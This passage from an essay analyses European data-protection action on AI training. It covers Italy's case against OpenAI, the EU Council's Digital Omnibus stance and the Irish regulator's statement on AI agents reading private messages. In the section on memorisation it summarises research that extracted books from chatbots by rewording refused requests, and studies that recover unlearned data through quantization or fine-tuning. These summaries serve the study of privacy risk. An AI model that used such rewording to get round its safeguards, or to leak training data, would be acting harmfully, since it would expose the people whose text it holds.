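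Programmers may be easier to replace than most people who supply training data. When a new version of Rust comes out, Stack Overflow has no old answers about it, but an AI developer can train on the documentation, or have a model write code and check whether it compiles. A compiler can't check whether a chatbot has understood how people in Cardiff joke with each other in Welsh, or what a patient finds frightening about a new treatment, so AI developers need people for that. If a few thousand Welsh speakers withheld their chats together, AI developers might notice the loss.

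As on Reddit, users would do better to threaten to withdraw their business as well as their data. If a chatbot company's subscribers cancelled together, it would lose their fees that month, no matter how many of their old conversations it had kept.

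## Italy's case against OpenAI and the difficulty of undoing training

Chatbot users can put pressure on OpenAI only if many of them leave at once, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took away a whole country's users with one order. On 30 March 2023 it told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there. The service returned about four weeks later with new notices and a form for objecting to training. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros, which achieved much less because a court annulled it in March 2026. Neither the order nor the fine changed the models OpenAI had already trained.

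### The order of March 2023

The case began with a bug on 20 March 2023, when some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats instead of their own and may have seen customers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The bug may have affected 440 people in Italy, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali fined OpenAI. In its earlier urgent order, the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on it, sometimes gave out false information about people and did not check users' ages.

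On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. Among other things, the company had to:

- tell people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, that it trained on their data
- give both users and non-users a way to object
- correct false statements about people, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible
- stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead
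- ask users their age, and plan a proper system for verifying it
- run an information campaign in the main Italian media.

OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met the conditions due by then. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis and added an opt-out form for people throughout the EU, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported. The form took under three weeks to build, but OpenAI could not reliably change what a trained model would say about someone. On correcting false statements, it said only that it was still researching the problem and that people could write in.

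Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to, and the timing supports this. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, and the Garante could offer that in return.

### What the fine was for

The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. The fine was the first for generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), and equalled about 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's 2023 revenue.

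| Violation | Fine in euros |
|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before training, poor information, no age checks | 9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | 5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante | 320,000 |

The Garante found only that OpenAI could not show it had chosen any legal basis before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, since the first draft of the company's assessment was dated 24 February 2023. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a language model. It sent that question to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which by then had become OpenAI's main European regulator.

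OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English and said that the company used people's content to improve and develop its services. The Garante thought that few readers would take this to mean training a generative model, and the Korean commission had taken a similar view of Scatter Lab's phrase "new service development". People who did not use ChatGPT were even less likely to find out that their data was used for training, and the Garante thought that those affected might include everyone in Italy with some trace on the web. OpenAI replied that it had described its use of public web data in research papers since 2019. The Garante answered that an average person was very unlikely to read them.

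More than a third of the fine was for how OpenAI had handled the information campaign. The company had placed an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper, bought space in two, put up a web page and offered to make a video. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which thought these measures would reach too few people. The Garante therefore ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and on the internet. The campaign had to explain that OpenAI collected data from users and non-users for training, and how they could object or ask for deletion.

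This was probably the most useful part of the decision for non-users, because people have to know about a right before they can use it. But a viewer who learned of the right from a television advertisement in 2025 would have been objecting to training that finished years earlier. The decision did not order OpenAI to retrain or delete anything.

### Why the court annulled the decision

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The appeal had already put the campaign order on hold. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante had no competence to make it, and did not examine the other nine. OpenAI therefore never had to run the second campaign.

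Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country normally answers to that country's data protection authority for cross-border processing. A company without one can face the authority of every EU country where it has users. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and the Irish commission recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. That was three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it decided them.

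The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that February, and it sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. The court read the opinion to mean that a pending case moves to the new lead authority whenever the company acquires an establishment before the final decision. The judge added that, to separate finished violations from continuing ones, an authority would have to examine the merits before anyone knew whether it was competent to decide the case. Other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin.

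Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the court never showed how the Irish commission could have power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it has none, nobody can punish what OpenAI did at the launch. They also warn that other companies could do the same. About a dozen authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by opening an office shortly before the first fine. The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), and presumes that the Irish commission will take up the alleged violations.

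Christakis and Monga have the stronger argument about the failure to report the breach, which was complete within three days of the bug. The gap matters less for training. Whether legitimate interest is a sufficient basis was already a question for the Irish regulator, and the Italian decision would not have settled it even if it had stood.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has temporarily removed the decision from its website. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment. Cross-Border Data Forum found that no other European authority had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

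### How a model memorises text

Suppose the Garante had won and OpenAI had trained on the woman's message to her friend about the tumour. The remedy a regulator should order would depend partly on whether the model still contained the message in any useful sense.

Models sometimes memorise passages, which means they can reproduce them almost word for word. Training raises the probability the model gives to each next word in its training text. If a passage appears many times in that text, those probabilities can become so high that the model completes the passage for anyone who types the opening.

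Small differences in the probability a model gives each correct word greatly change how often it reproduces a whole passage. If the model gives each correct word of a 50-word passage a probability of 99 per cent, it will reproduce the passage about 60 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. An inspector who tried ten times at that rate would probably conclude that the passage was not there, even though a thousand attempts would almost certainly produce it.

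In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang published *Extracting books from production language models*, an experiment on commercial chatbots. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they tried many altered versions of the request until one worked, and then kept asking for more. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 without altering the request. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 per cent.

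This refutes Scatter Lab's claim about Iruda that a model cannot leak text because it holds only numbers. It is much weaker evidence that a model could leak the woman's message. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the web, whereas her message might appear in the training data once, and nobody but her friend would know how it began. Rare text is less likely to leak, but it still can. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues got an older model, GPT-2, to output a person's name, email address and phone number that appeared in only one document in its training data.

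### When a model counts as anonymous

European authorities disagreed about what this means in law. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models do not store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the relationships among them. If so, a person could demand that a company delete a message from its dataset but could make no demands about the model.

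The European Data Protection Board took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, three days before the Garante announced its fine. The Irish commission had asked for the opinion after its dealings with Meta over training on public posts. According to the Board, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or get such data, intentionally or not, by asking the model questions. An authority has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer has to document why it thinks the model is anonymous.

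The Board's view fits the extraction results better than Hamburg's does, but it leaves each authority to decide how unlikely extraction must be. If someone who already knows a message's first line can extract the message once in 200 tries, authorities could reasonably disagree about whether that is unlikely enough.

The opinion also covers models whose training was unlawful, and the answer depends on who is using the model and what is still in it:

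- If the developer uses a model that still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
- If another company uses such a model, it should have made suitable checks on how the developer trained it.
- If the model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The law still covers new personal data, such as what users type in.

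In each case an authority can act against the training itself by fining the company or ordering it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the company cannot separate that data from the rest, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate.

The rule on anonymous models gives developers a good reason to prevent memorisation, but it also lets a company that broke the law keep a profitable model as long as nobody can extract the messages from it. That is the right result for someone who worries only about exposure, but it does nothing for a person who objects to the use itself, as many of Scatter Lab's customers did, except perhaps give them the satisfaction of seeing the company fined.

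### Four remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | How to test it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering outputs | Some harmless answers blocked | Try to get the text past the filter | The model, unchanged |
| Unlearning | Extra training, and some damage to other abilities | Try to recover the text | Often, traces that someone can recover |
| Retraining without the data | A new training run | Inspect the new dataset | The same facts in other documents |
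| Deleting the model | The product | Inspect the company's systems | Copies that others hold |

Filtering is the cheapest and quickest option. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Guido Scorza, a member of the four-person board of the Garante, which had just fined OpenAI. Such a filter protects the person it is for, but it also stops the chatbot from answering questions about anyone else with the same name. A filter that looks for exact sentences misses paraphrases, and Ahmed and colleagues got around the safeguards on Claude by rewording their requests. If the developer has published the model's parameters, people can also run the model without the filter.

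Unlearning means training the model further to remove the influence of particular data. An engineer typically adjusts the parameters to make the model less likely to produce the woman's message, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its ability to write. Ideally, the model then behaves exactly as if it had never been trained on the message. Checking this directly would require training a comparison model without the message, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Researchers therefore test the method by trying to recover the information from the model.

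Information that a model has been trained to forget can often be recovered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With methods that also tried to protect the model's other abilities, the model kept an average of 21 per cent of what it was supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the model by rounding its parameters, which developers routinely do to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. The likely reason is that these methods change each parameter only slightly, so rounding often returns it to the value it had before. A company using such a method could pass a regulator's test with the full model, then unintentionally restore most of the information by compressing it.

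Deeb and Roger (2024) found a second way to recover deleted information. They retrained a model that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts on some of those facts, then asked it about the others. On these it recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy. Learning some of the facts should not have taught it the others, so they must still have been in the model. This test is better than retraining the model on the deleted text and timing how fast it learns, because in Marosi and Antal's 2026 experiment with Rust, a model trained on hardly any Rust also caught up quickly. The result is worrying for private messages, since a former friend who has half of a conversation might be able to use it to recover the other half.

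*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues, describes a more robust method. They put a model through unlearning, then trained a partly scrambled copy of it on its outputs alone. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted attempts to recover the removed knowledge as well as a model retrained from scratch did. The method needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computing used for retraining, a small enough saving that many developers would rather retrain.

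Retraining is the most reliable way to remove the message's own influence, and the easiest to verify, because an inspector can search the new dataset for the message. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so no regulator could sensibly demand a new model for every person who objects. But developers regularly replace their models anyway, and leaving the woman's message out of the next training run would add very little expense. The company could use a filter until then. This combination seems the best that a regulator can usually order for one person. However, the company must find the message, which is hard if it appears in somebody else's chat without her name. Her friend may also have described the illness in another chat that stays in the dataset, just as most passages that also appeared in The New York Times stayed in the dataset when Fan and colleagues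 removed news publishers. And if the developer trains the new model partly on the old model's output, some of the influence may return.

### Deleting the model: Everalbum

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against deceptive business practices, has gone as far as having models deleted. Everalbum ran Ever, an app that stored people's photos and videos. According to the FTC's complaint of January 2021, the company used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had misled many users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them.

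Everalbum settled, and the FTC's final order of May 2021 required it to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The company paid no fine. The FTC's reason was that Everalbum should not keep what it had gained through deception, so it did not need to ask whether anyone could extract a face from the models, as a European authority applying the Board's opinion might. Requiring deletion on that ground is a better answer to people who object to the use itself, and it deters other companies more than a fine they can treat as a business expense.

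The order was less of a burden than it appears, because Everalbum had closed the app in 2020 and, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that did not use Ever users' data. Deleting a chatbot in daily use would be harder. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy by March 2023, and most would have been angry to lose it permanently over a message they had never seen. Polanyi's warning about protections that stop an industry without offering an alternative applies here. An authority that ordered deletion but gave the developer a year to train a lawful replacement would avoid most of this problem, although the unlawful model would keep running in the meantime.

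### Past harm in mills, fields and models

The factory laws did not undo past harm either. When Parliament limited children's working hours in 1833, the law did not straighten the legs of a boy who had already been deformed by years of standing at a machine. Damage to land varies more in how long it lasts. A river may clear within a few years after a mill stops dumping dye in it, but a hillside that has lost its soil can stay bare for generations. So the fact that a regulator cannot reverse training does not by itself make conversation a special case.

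Copying makes an order to stop less effective at preventing harm. A mill owner who sent a boy home after nine hours could do him no more damage that day, but a company that stops collecting messages still has its model, which may reproduce one of them next year.

In another respect the woman is better off than the boy. He had already been injured, whereas her message may stay in a model for years without anyone seeing it. If the company filters its outputs now and leaves the message out of its next model, she may never be harmed. That depends on where the copies are. A regulator can reach a model that runs only on one company's servers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or a forum post that every large developer has scraped. In those cases the regulator is in a much worse position than any factory inspector was.

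Speed therefore matters more than it did in the mills. Three years passed between the Garante's first order and the annulment of its fine, and OpenAI had replaced the models well before then. Ireland's commission moved faster in August 2024, when it went to the High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case was over by September, as Cross-Border Data Forum recounts. Other countries keep this kind of power under the Rome judgment. The Tribunale di Roma noted that any authority concerned may still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, and the GDPR allows these to last up to three months. That is a short time to judge a company's training practices, but the Garante's March 2023 order achieved most of its results within a month.

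## The European Union's competing decisions on training data in 2026

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT after OpenAI had already trained its models. In late 2026 two European bodies made competing decisions about what companies may train on in future. On 21 October the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments vote on laws, agreed that companies should be able to develop AI with personal data without asking for consent. On 4 December Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the main European regulator for some of the largest technology companies, announced that several of them had dropped plans to train AI on private messages.

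The Council's decision covers far more data than the Irish announcement but has no legal force yet. The Irish announcement relies on promises whose terms nobody has published.

### The Council's change of mind

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council and the European Parliament each adopt a position on a proposal, and all three then negotiate a final text. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. One new provision, Article 88c, would have let companies rely on legitimate interest when they develop or run AI.

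EU governments at first opposed Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they had taken "an explicit stance" against it in a draft dated 15 April 2026. This went further than the EU's data protection authorities, which had accepted the idea in February as long as it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). Liberties, a civil liberties group, was surprised that the Council was defending the core of the GDPR while Parliament seemed readier to weaken it.

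Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported that the idea of letting AI systems rely on legitimate interest was back in a draft of 21 May, after an absence of about five weeks. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, included it only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights or duties by itself. Thirteen groups, most of them business associations, complained in IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026) that a recital "does not give businesses the certainty they need". By 21 September the Irish government, which was chairing the Council's meetings, had again proposed a binding provision, now numbered Article 88bis. The governments agreed on a version a month later.

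Article 88bis is still only part of a negotiating position. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and any line could change in the negotiations that follow. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection, while the other, the centre-right Aura Salla, wants real deregulation. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members.

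### What the Council changed in the Commission's proposal

| | European Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Legitimate interest (Article 88c) | Legitimate interest (Article 88bis) |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower, leaving out information that its holder cannot realistically link to a person | Unchanged, with a new rule on pseudonymised data |
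| Right to object to AI training | Unconditional | The existing right, which a company can sometimes override |
| Sensitive data | Allowed if the company cannot feasibly remove it | Allowed on similar terms, but only if it is there incidentally |

Suppose a messaging company sends an AI developer the messages of the woman with the tumour, after replacing her name with a code. Under the Commission's definition, the messages would not be personal data for a developer that had no realistic way to identify her, so the GDPR would not restrict its training on them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

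The Council left the definition unchanged, but Cornelißen points out that the Council also brought back part of the Commission's idea in a new Article 25a. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. It would count again if the third party gave it to someone who can, and a contractor that processes data on another company's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. The developer in the example might therefore still be free to train on the messages, but only if it could not identify the woman, which is hard to guarantee with free text. A message that mentions a scan, a treatment date and children who have not been told may identify her without her name. The European Data Protection Board is supposed to explain what good pseudonymisation looks like, and the effect of Article 25a will depend heavily on that explanation.

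The GDPR forbids companies to process sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life, unless an exception applies. The Council's new exception covers sensitive data that ends up in training data by accident. A developer must delete any that it finds. If that is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. So a developer that scraped a general forum and picked up a post about chemotherapy could use the exception, but one that deliberately scraped a forum for cancer patients could not.

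The June draft also excluded from the exception anything people give an AI system while using it. If the final law keeps that exclusion, a company could not use the exception to train on a patient's questions to a chatbot about her tumour. The business groups objected that operators "cannot control what users choose to disclose to a live system", which is true, but operators can still choose which chats they train on.

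The Council's text gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission wanted the right to be unconditional. The Council refers instead to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR, which depends on a person's own situation. Someone who simply dislikes the idea of a chatbot learning from her old posts would clearly succeed under the Commission's text, but under the Council's she would have to rely on the company to offer an opt-out voluntarily.

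In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, a European federation of education unions, objected that the leaked September draft had dropped the Commission's specific exclusion for children and its requirements on transparency and on using as little data as possible. Companies would still have to consider children's interests under the general rules for legitimate interest. ETUCE argues that this is too little for schools, because countries interpret those rules differently and a pupil's records can reveal special needs, behaviour and family circumstances.

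### The charge of "digital expropriation"

Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who presented the agreement, told the press that the Omnibus would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The European Commission describes data as "a key resource to fuel innovation". The business groups argued more specifically that a small developer in Prague or Zagreb faces long, expensive and uncertain legal assessments before it can train on personal data, and that the answer may differ between countries.

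The privacy campaign group noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that AI companies' profits would typically outweigh people's right to privacy, even for people who were never customers of an AI company and for chats they typed decades ago. The group also dismisses the safeguards the Council added. These refer to the right to object and to companies' duty to put the GDPR into practice, and both would apply anyway.

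The campaigners are right about the safeguards, but they go too far when they claim that any processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. As Cornelißen explains, companies would still have to weigh their interest against the interests of the people affected. Article 88bis settles only that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, which few regulators denied.

The teachers' unions state the worry more carefully, saying that the article would create a "legislative presumption" that AI development is valuable to society, which would tilt the balance against students and staff. This seems plausible, because a judge weighing the woman's privacy against a developer's interest would know that lawmakers had singled out AI for special mention. Until a court decides such a case, we can only guess how much that would influence the judge.

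"Expropriation" is also an odd word for what would happen, because people would keep their messages and receive nothing, whereas a farmer whose field is expropriated loses it and is normally entitled to compensation. Many companies already train without consent, so the main thing people would lose is a good chance of persuading a court that this is illegal. That chance has some value, particularly to those who wrote their posts before anyone trained chatbots.

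Supporters and critics also disagree about who would gain. The business groups expect the rule to help small European companies, while noyb expects most of the benefit to go to Google, Meta and other American companies that have collected data for decades. Both could easily be right. A clear rule would save a start-up more in legal fees, relative to its size, than it would save a large company, but the start-up would still lack the twenty years of users' emails that a large company may hold. Salla, who supports looser rules, seems to recognize this problem, since she wants the EU to raise European data in trade talks so that American companies at least have to pay for it.

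Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia had a different objection. They argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology, because lawmakers would then have to revise it for every new one. Also, if a company can justify its use of data more easily by adding an AI component, it has a reason to add one whether or not its customers need it. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify any use of real personal data for training.

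### How Germany voted

In its October statement, noyb wrote that the Council had approved the AI provision "with the support of Germany". But *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Cornelißen names the same three countries but relies on netzpolitik.org, so this is not independent confirmation.

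The two accounts are probably about different things. The governments voted on the whole package, which also covers cookies, trade secrets and the reporting of cyberattacks. Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, an advance impact assessment, and a wait of three months, not four, before websites could ask again about cookies. None of these is an objection to AI training. A month earlier, noyb's *KI* (2026) had reported that Germany supported the AI training provision and wanted to go further by limiting people's rights to be informed and to have false data about them corrected. Ströbele Romero also describes Germany as the country pressing hardest for changes to the GDPR. She reports that Germany had held up an earlier vote and proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit groups and individuals from the law altogether.

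Germany therefore seems to have supported Article 88bis but voted against the package that contained it. Noyb's account is fair about the provision but misleading about the vote. Estonia, which had objected to the AI provision itself, voted the same way as Germany, so the votes do not reliably show what governments think about training data.

### How an agent reads messages from people who never used it

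The Irish decision concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user by working with other software. An agent needs access to be useful. Suppose the friend of the woman with the tumour wants help with her calendar:

1. The friend connects an agent to her messaging account and allows it to read her conversations.
2. The agent looks through recent messages for appointments and finds the woman's text about starting treatment on Monday.
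3. It passes the text to a model on the company's servers, which works out that the friend has promised a lift to the hospital.
4. The company keeps a record of all this, and could later train a model on it.

The woman agreed to none of these steps and probably knows nothing about them. Encrypting the message on its way to her friend's phone would not have helped, because the agent can read whatever the friend can read. The second person in each chat Scatter Lab collected had not agreed either, but its customers had to export conversations one at a time. An agent connected to an account may read every conversation in it, and new ones as they arrive.

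In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that these tools involve "access on an unprecedented scale" to some of the most private data about a person. Several companies had planned to train their models on what the tools extracted from private messages, but promised not to after a few weeks of talks with the regulator.

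The regulator stated that training on private communications intrudes seriously on users and non-users and "is not compliant with the GDPR". It did not explain which provisions such training breaks, but its reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The friend cannot consent for the woman. Legitimate interest is the obvious alternative legal basis, but she could hardly expect a text to one friend to become training material for a company she had never dealt with. The company also probably does not need her message, since it could pay people to fill an inbox with invented ones.

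A company could still dispute this in court. The regulator published a statement rather than a formal decision against a named company, and its view of the law has not yet been tested on appeal.

### What the companies promised

The regulator did not name the companies that made the promises, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* notes. It called the commitments "clear" but did not publish their wording or disclose whether they are legally binding, how long they last or what happens if a company breaks one. It promised only to make sure that the companies keep their word and to take further action where necessary. By contrast, when the Irish regulator took X to the High Court in 2024 over training on public posts, the public knew which company had agreed to stop.

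This secrecy makes the promises hard for anyone else to use. The woman cannot tell whether the company behind her friend's agent made one. A journalist who found private emails in a model's training data would not know whether its developer had broken a promise or never made one.

The secrecy arises partly because the Irish regulator does much of its AI work through supervision, discussing products with companies and recommending changes. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of this work. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the number of such discussions about AI had risen significantly, partly because of generative AI, and that the regulator expected more cases involving agents. The statement on private messages followed about ten weeks later.

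Supervision is much faster than the procedure that led to the Garante's fine. The Irish regulator stopped several companies within weeks, apparently before they had trained on anything. But a promise made in a private discussion sets no binding precedent for other companies, and outsiders cannot judge whether the regulator asked for enough.

The use of sensitive data is less settled. The regulator told the companies they could train on such data only in full compliance with the GDPR, and several promised not to use it. Talks on this and other issues were continuing in December.

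For other personal data, people still have to opt out. The regulator reminded them of this right in its statement and encouraged them to read each company's policy. The woman's public posts about her treatment therefore get no new protection, and neither do her chats with a chatbot, unless they contain sensitive data that a company has promised to leave out.

The boundary between a private message and a chat is not obvious either. If the agent tells the friend, "You are driving to the hospital on Monday", that sentence is part of the friend's chat with the agent but comes from the woman's message. The regulator referred to data "extracted from private message services", which ought to include it. It is less clear whether that wording covers a message the friend pastes into an ordinary chatbot to ask how to reply, since the words are just as private but no agent extracted them.

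### Lawmakers and the market for training data

Polanyi thought that governments had to work hard to create free markets, as the British Parliament did with its enclosure acts. The making of Article 88bis fits this account. Companies asked for more law because they wanted a binding article where the Council had offered a recital. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on Truth on the Market, a free-market blog sceptical of the data protection authorities, also recommended adopting Article 88c. It regretted that the governments had deleted a second provision, which would have let a body other than the European Data Protection Board interpret parts of the GDPR.

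A simpler reading is that the Omnibus only settles the legal status of what companies already do. Cornelißen describes Article 88bis as writing a disputed practice into law, and the ministers spoke of clarification and simplification. On this reading, companies rather than governments built the business, and lawmakers are now clarifying the law.

The simpler reading gets the order of events right, but it cannot explain why anyone fought over Article 88bis. If the article changed nothing, thirteen groups would not have written to ministers to save it. They wanted it because companies invest less when a court might later declare their data unlawful, and only lawmakers can remove that risk. With Article 88bis, companies would largely win what Giraudo and colleagues call their "commodification bet".

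This is still a weaker kind of market-building than Polanyi described. The Poor Law of 1834 pushed people into selling their labour by taking away the alternative, whereas Article 88bis would not make anyone write a message. It would not create much of a market either, because a company that trains on data it already holds buys nothing. Salla's plan to make American companies pay for European data would be closer to a market, although it is unclear whether any of the money would reach the people who wrote the data.

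### Protection, planned and unplanned

Polanyi's second claim was that nobody planned the protection, which came piece by piece as people ran into particular problems. The Irish statement looks like a good example. Companies began connecting agents to inboxes, the regulator saw what this meant for the people who write to those inboxes, and it stopped one use of one kind of data without setting out a general theory of what AI companies may take. The opponents of Article 88bis also had separate concerns. Teachers' unions wanted to protect pupils from harm and their own members from surveillance at work, while Estonia, Latvia and Bulgaria cared about how the GDPR is drafted.

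But the Irish regulator was applying a law that Europeans had planned. The GDPR covers personal data in every industry, and lawmakers adopted it years before anyone connected a chatbot to an email inbox. Parliament in London had to pass a new act for each danger, such as narrow chimneys, because it had no general law against harmful work that inspectors could apply. The Irish regulator could respond within weeks because it didn't need new legislation. Polanyi's claim therefore fits the enforcement of data protection better than its design.

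The other half of Polanyi's claim, that laissez-faire was planned, does not fit perfectly either. The Council rejected the AI provision in April, brought it back as a recital in May, and made it binding in October. By June, governments had already been through five compromise texts. This looks more like tired negotiators seeking something that enough countries would accept than a plan to free the market in data.

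The two decisions are also more compatible than they seem. Article 88bis would keep the balancing test, and the Irish regulator could go on finding that private messages fail it. The risk is that companies would cite the new article to argue that the messages pass. The June draft addressed this by ruling out legitimate interest as a legal basis wherever another law explicitly requires consent, but the business groups wanted that caveat removed. Parliament could do better by writing the Irish position into the Omnibus as an exception for private communications. The exception would bind even companies that have made no promises, and it would still apply if the regulator's leadership changed.

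### Banning a class of data before training

A ban that applies before training keeps the woman's message out of the model, so engineers don't face the difficulty of removing it later.

Such a ban does not prevent copying, however. The agent has to read the message to do its job, and the company may keep a copy, which could leak. As far as outsiders know, the promises are only about training. The company might also change its policy, as Anthropic did for consumers' chats. A ban on training would therefore work much better alongside a duty to delete messages once the agent has finished the task.

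How well a ban works also depends on how lawmakers define the class of data it covers. Private messages are defined by where they come from, so a company can comply without reading any of them by telling its engineers to keep everything that arrives through a connected inbox out of the training data. An inspector can check compliance by looking at which sources feed the training data, which is much easier than searching for one woman's text.

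Sensitive data is defined by its content, so a company has to find health information before it can keep it out of a training set. A filter that catches "tumour" may miss "the thing they saw on the scan". The business groups complained about this "identify-to-avoid" logic and concluded that the rules should be looser. They have a point about the practical difficulty, but one could equally conclude that lawmakers should ban more data by its source, such as everything from patient portals, school platforms and private inboxes, and rely on filters only for the rest.

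A ban based on the data's source also has gaps. If the friend posts a screenshot of the message on a forum, a scraper will collect it as a public post. Nothing in the file shows that the message was once private, so lawmakers can hardly expect the scraper's operator to know. But this exposes only the messages that somebody has chosen to publish, not every conversation in every connected account.

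Users also face a drawback, because agents that never train on real inboxes may be worse at understanding them. Someone who relies on an agent to manage a disability or a large family might prefer a better one. A developer could train on volunteers' inboxes, but these are full of other people's messages, so it would need those people's consent too or have to use only what the volunteers wrote. It could also pay writers to invent correspondence. Either option would cost more than using what the agents already read, which would put the developer at a disadvantage against competitors that did not spend the money. The ten-hour day dealt with this problem by binding every mill at once. The Irish regulator's view of the law applies to every company it oversees, but only the companies that made promises are known to have accepted it, and only the regulator knows that they have.

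The promises also seem to apply only in Europe, although people send messages beyond it. Telecompaper describes the promises as covering training in Europe. If the woman lives in Dublin and her friend has moved to Boston, the friend may connect the same agent to an American account that contains the text about Monday's treatment.
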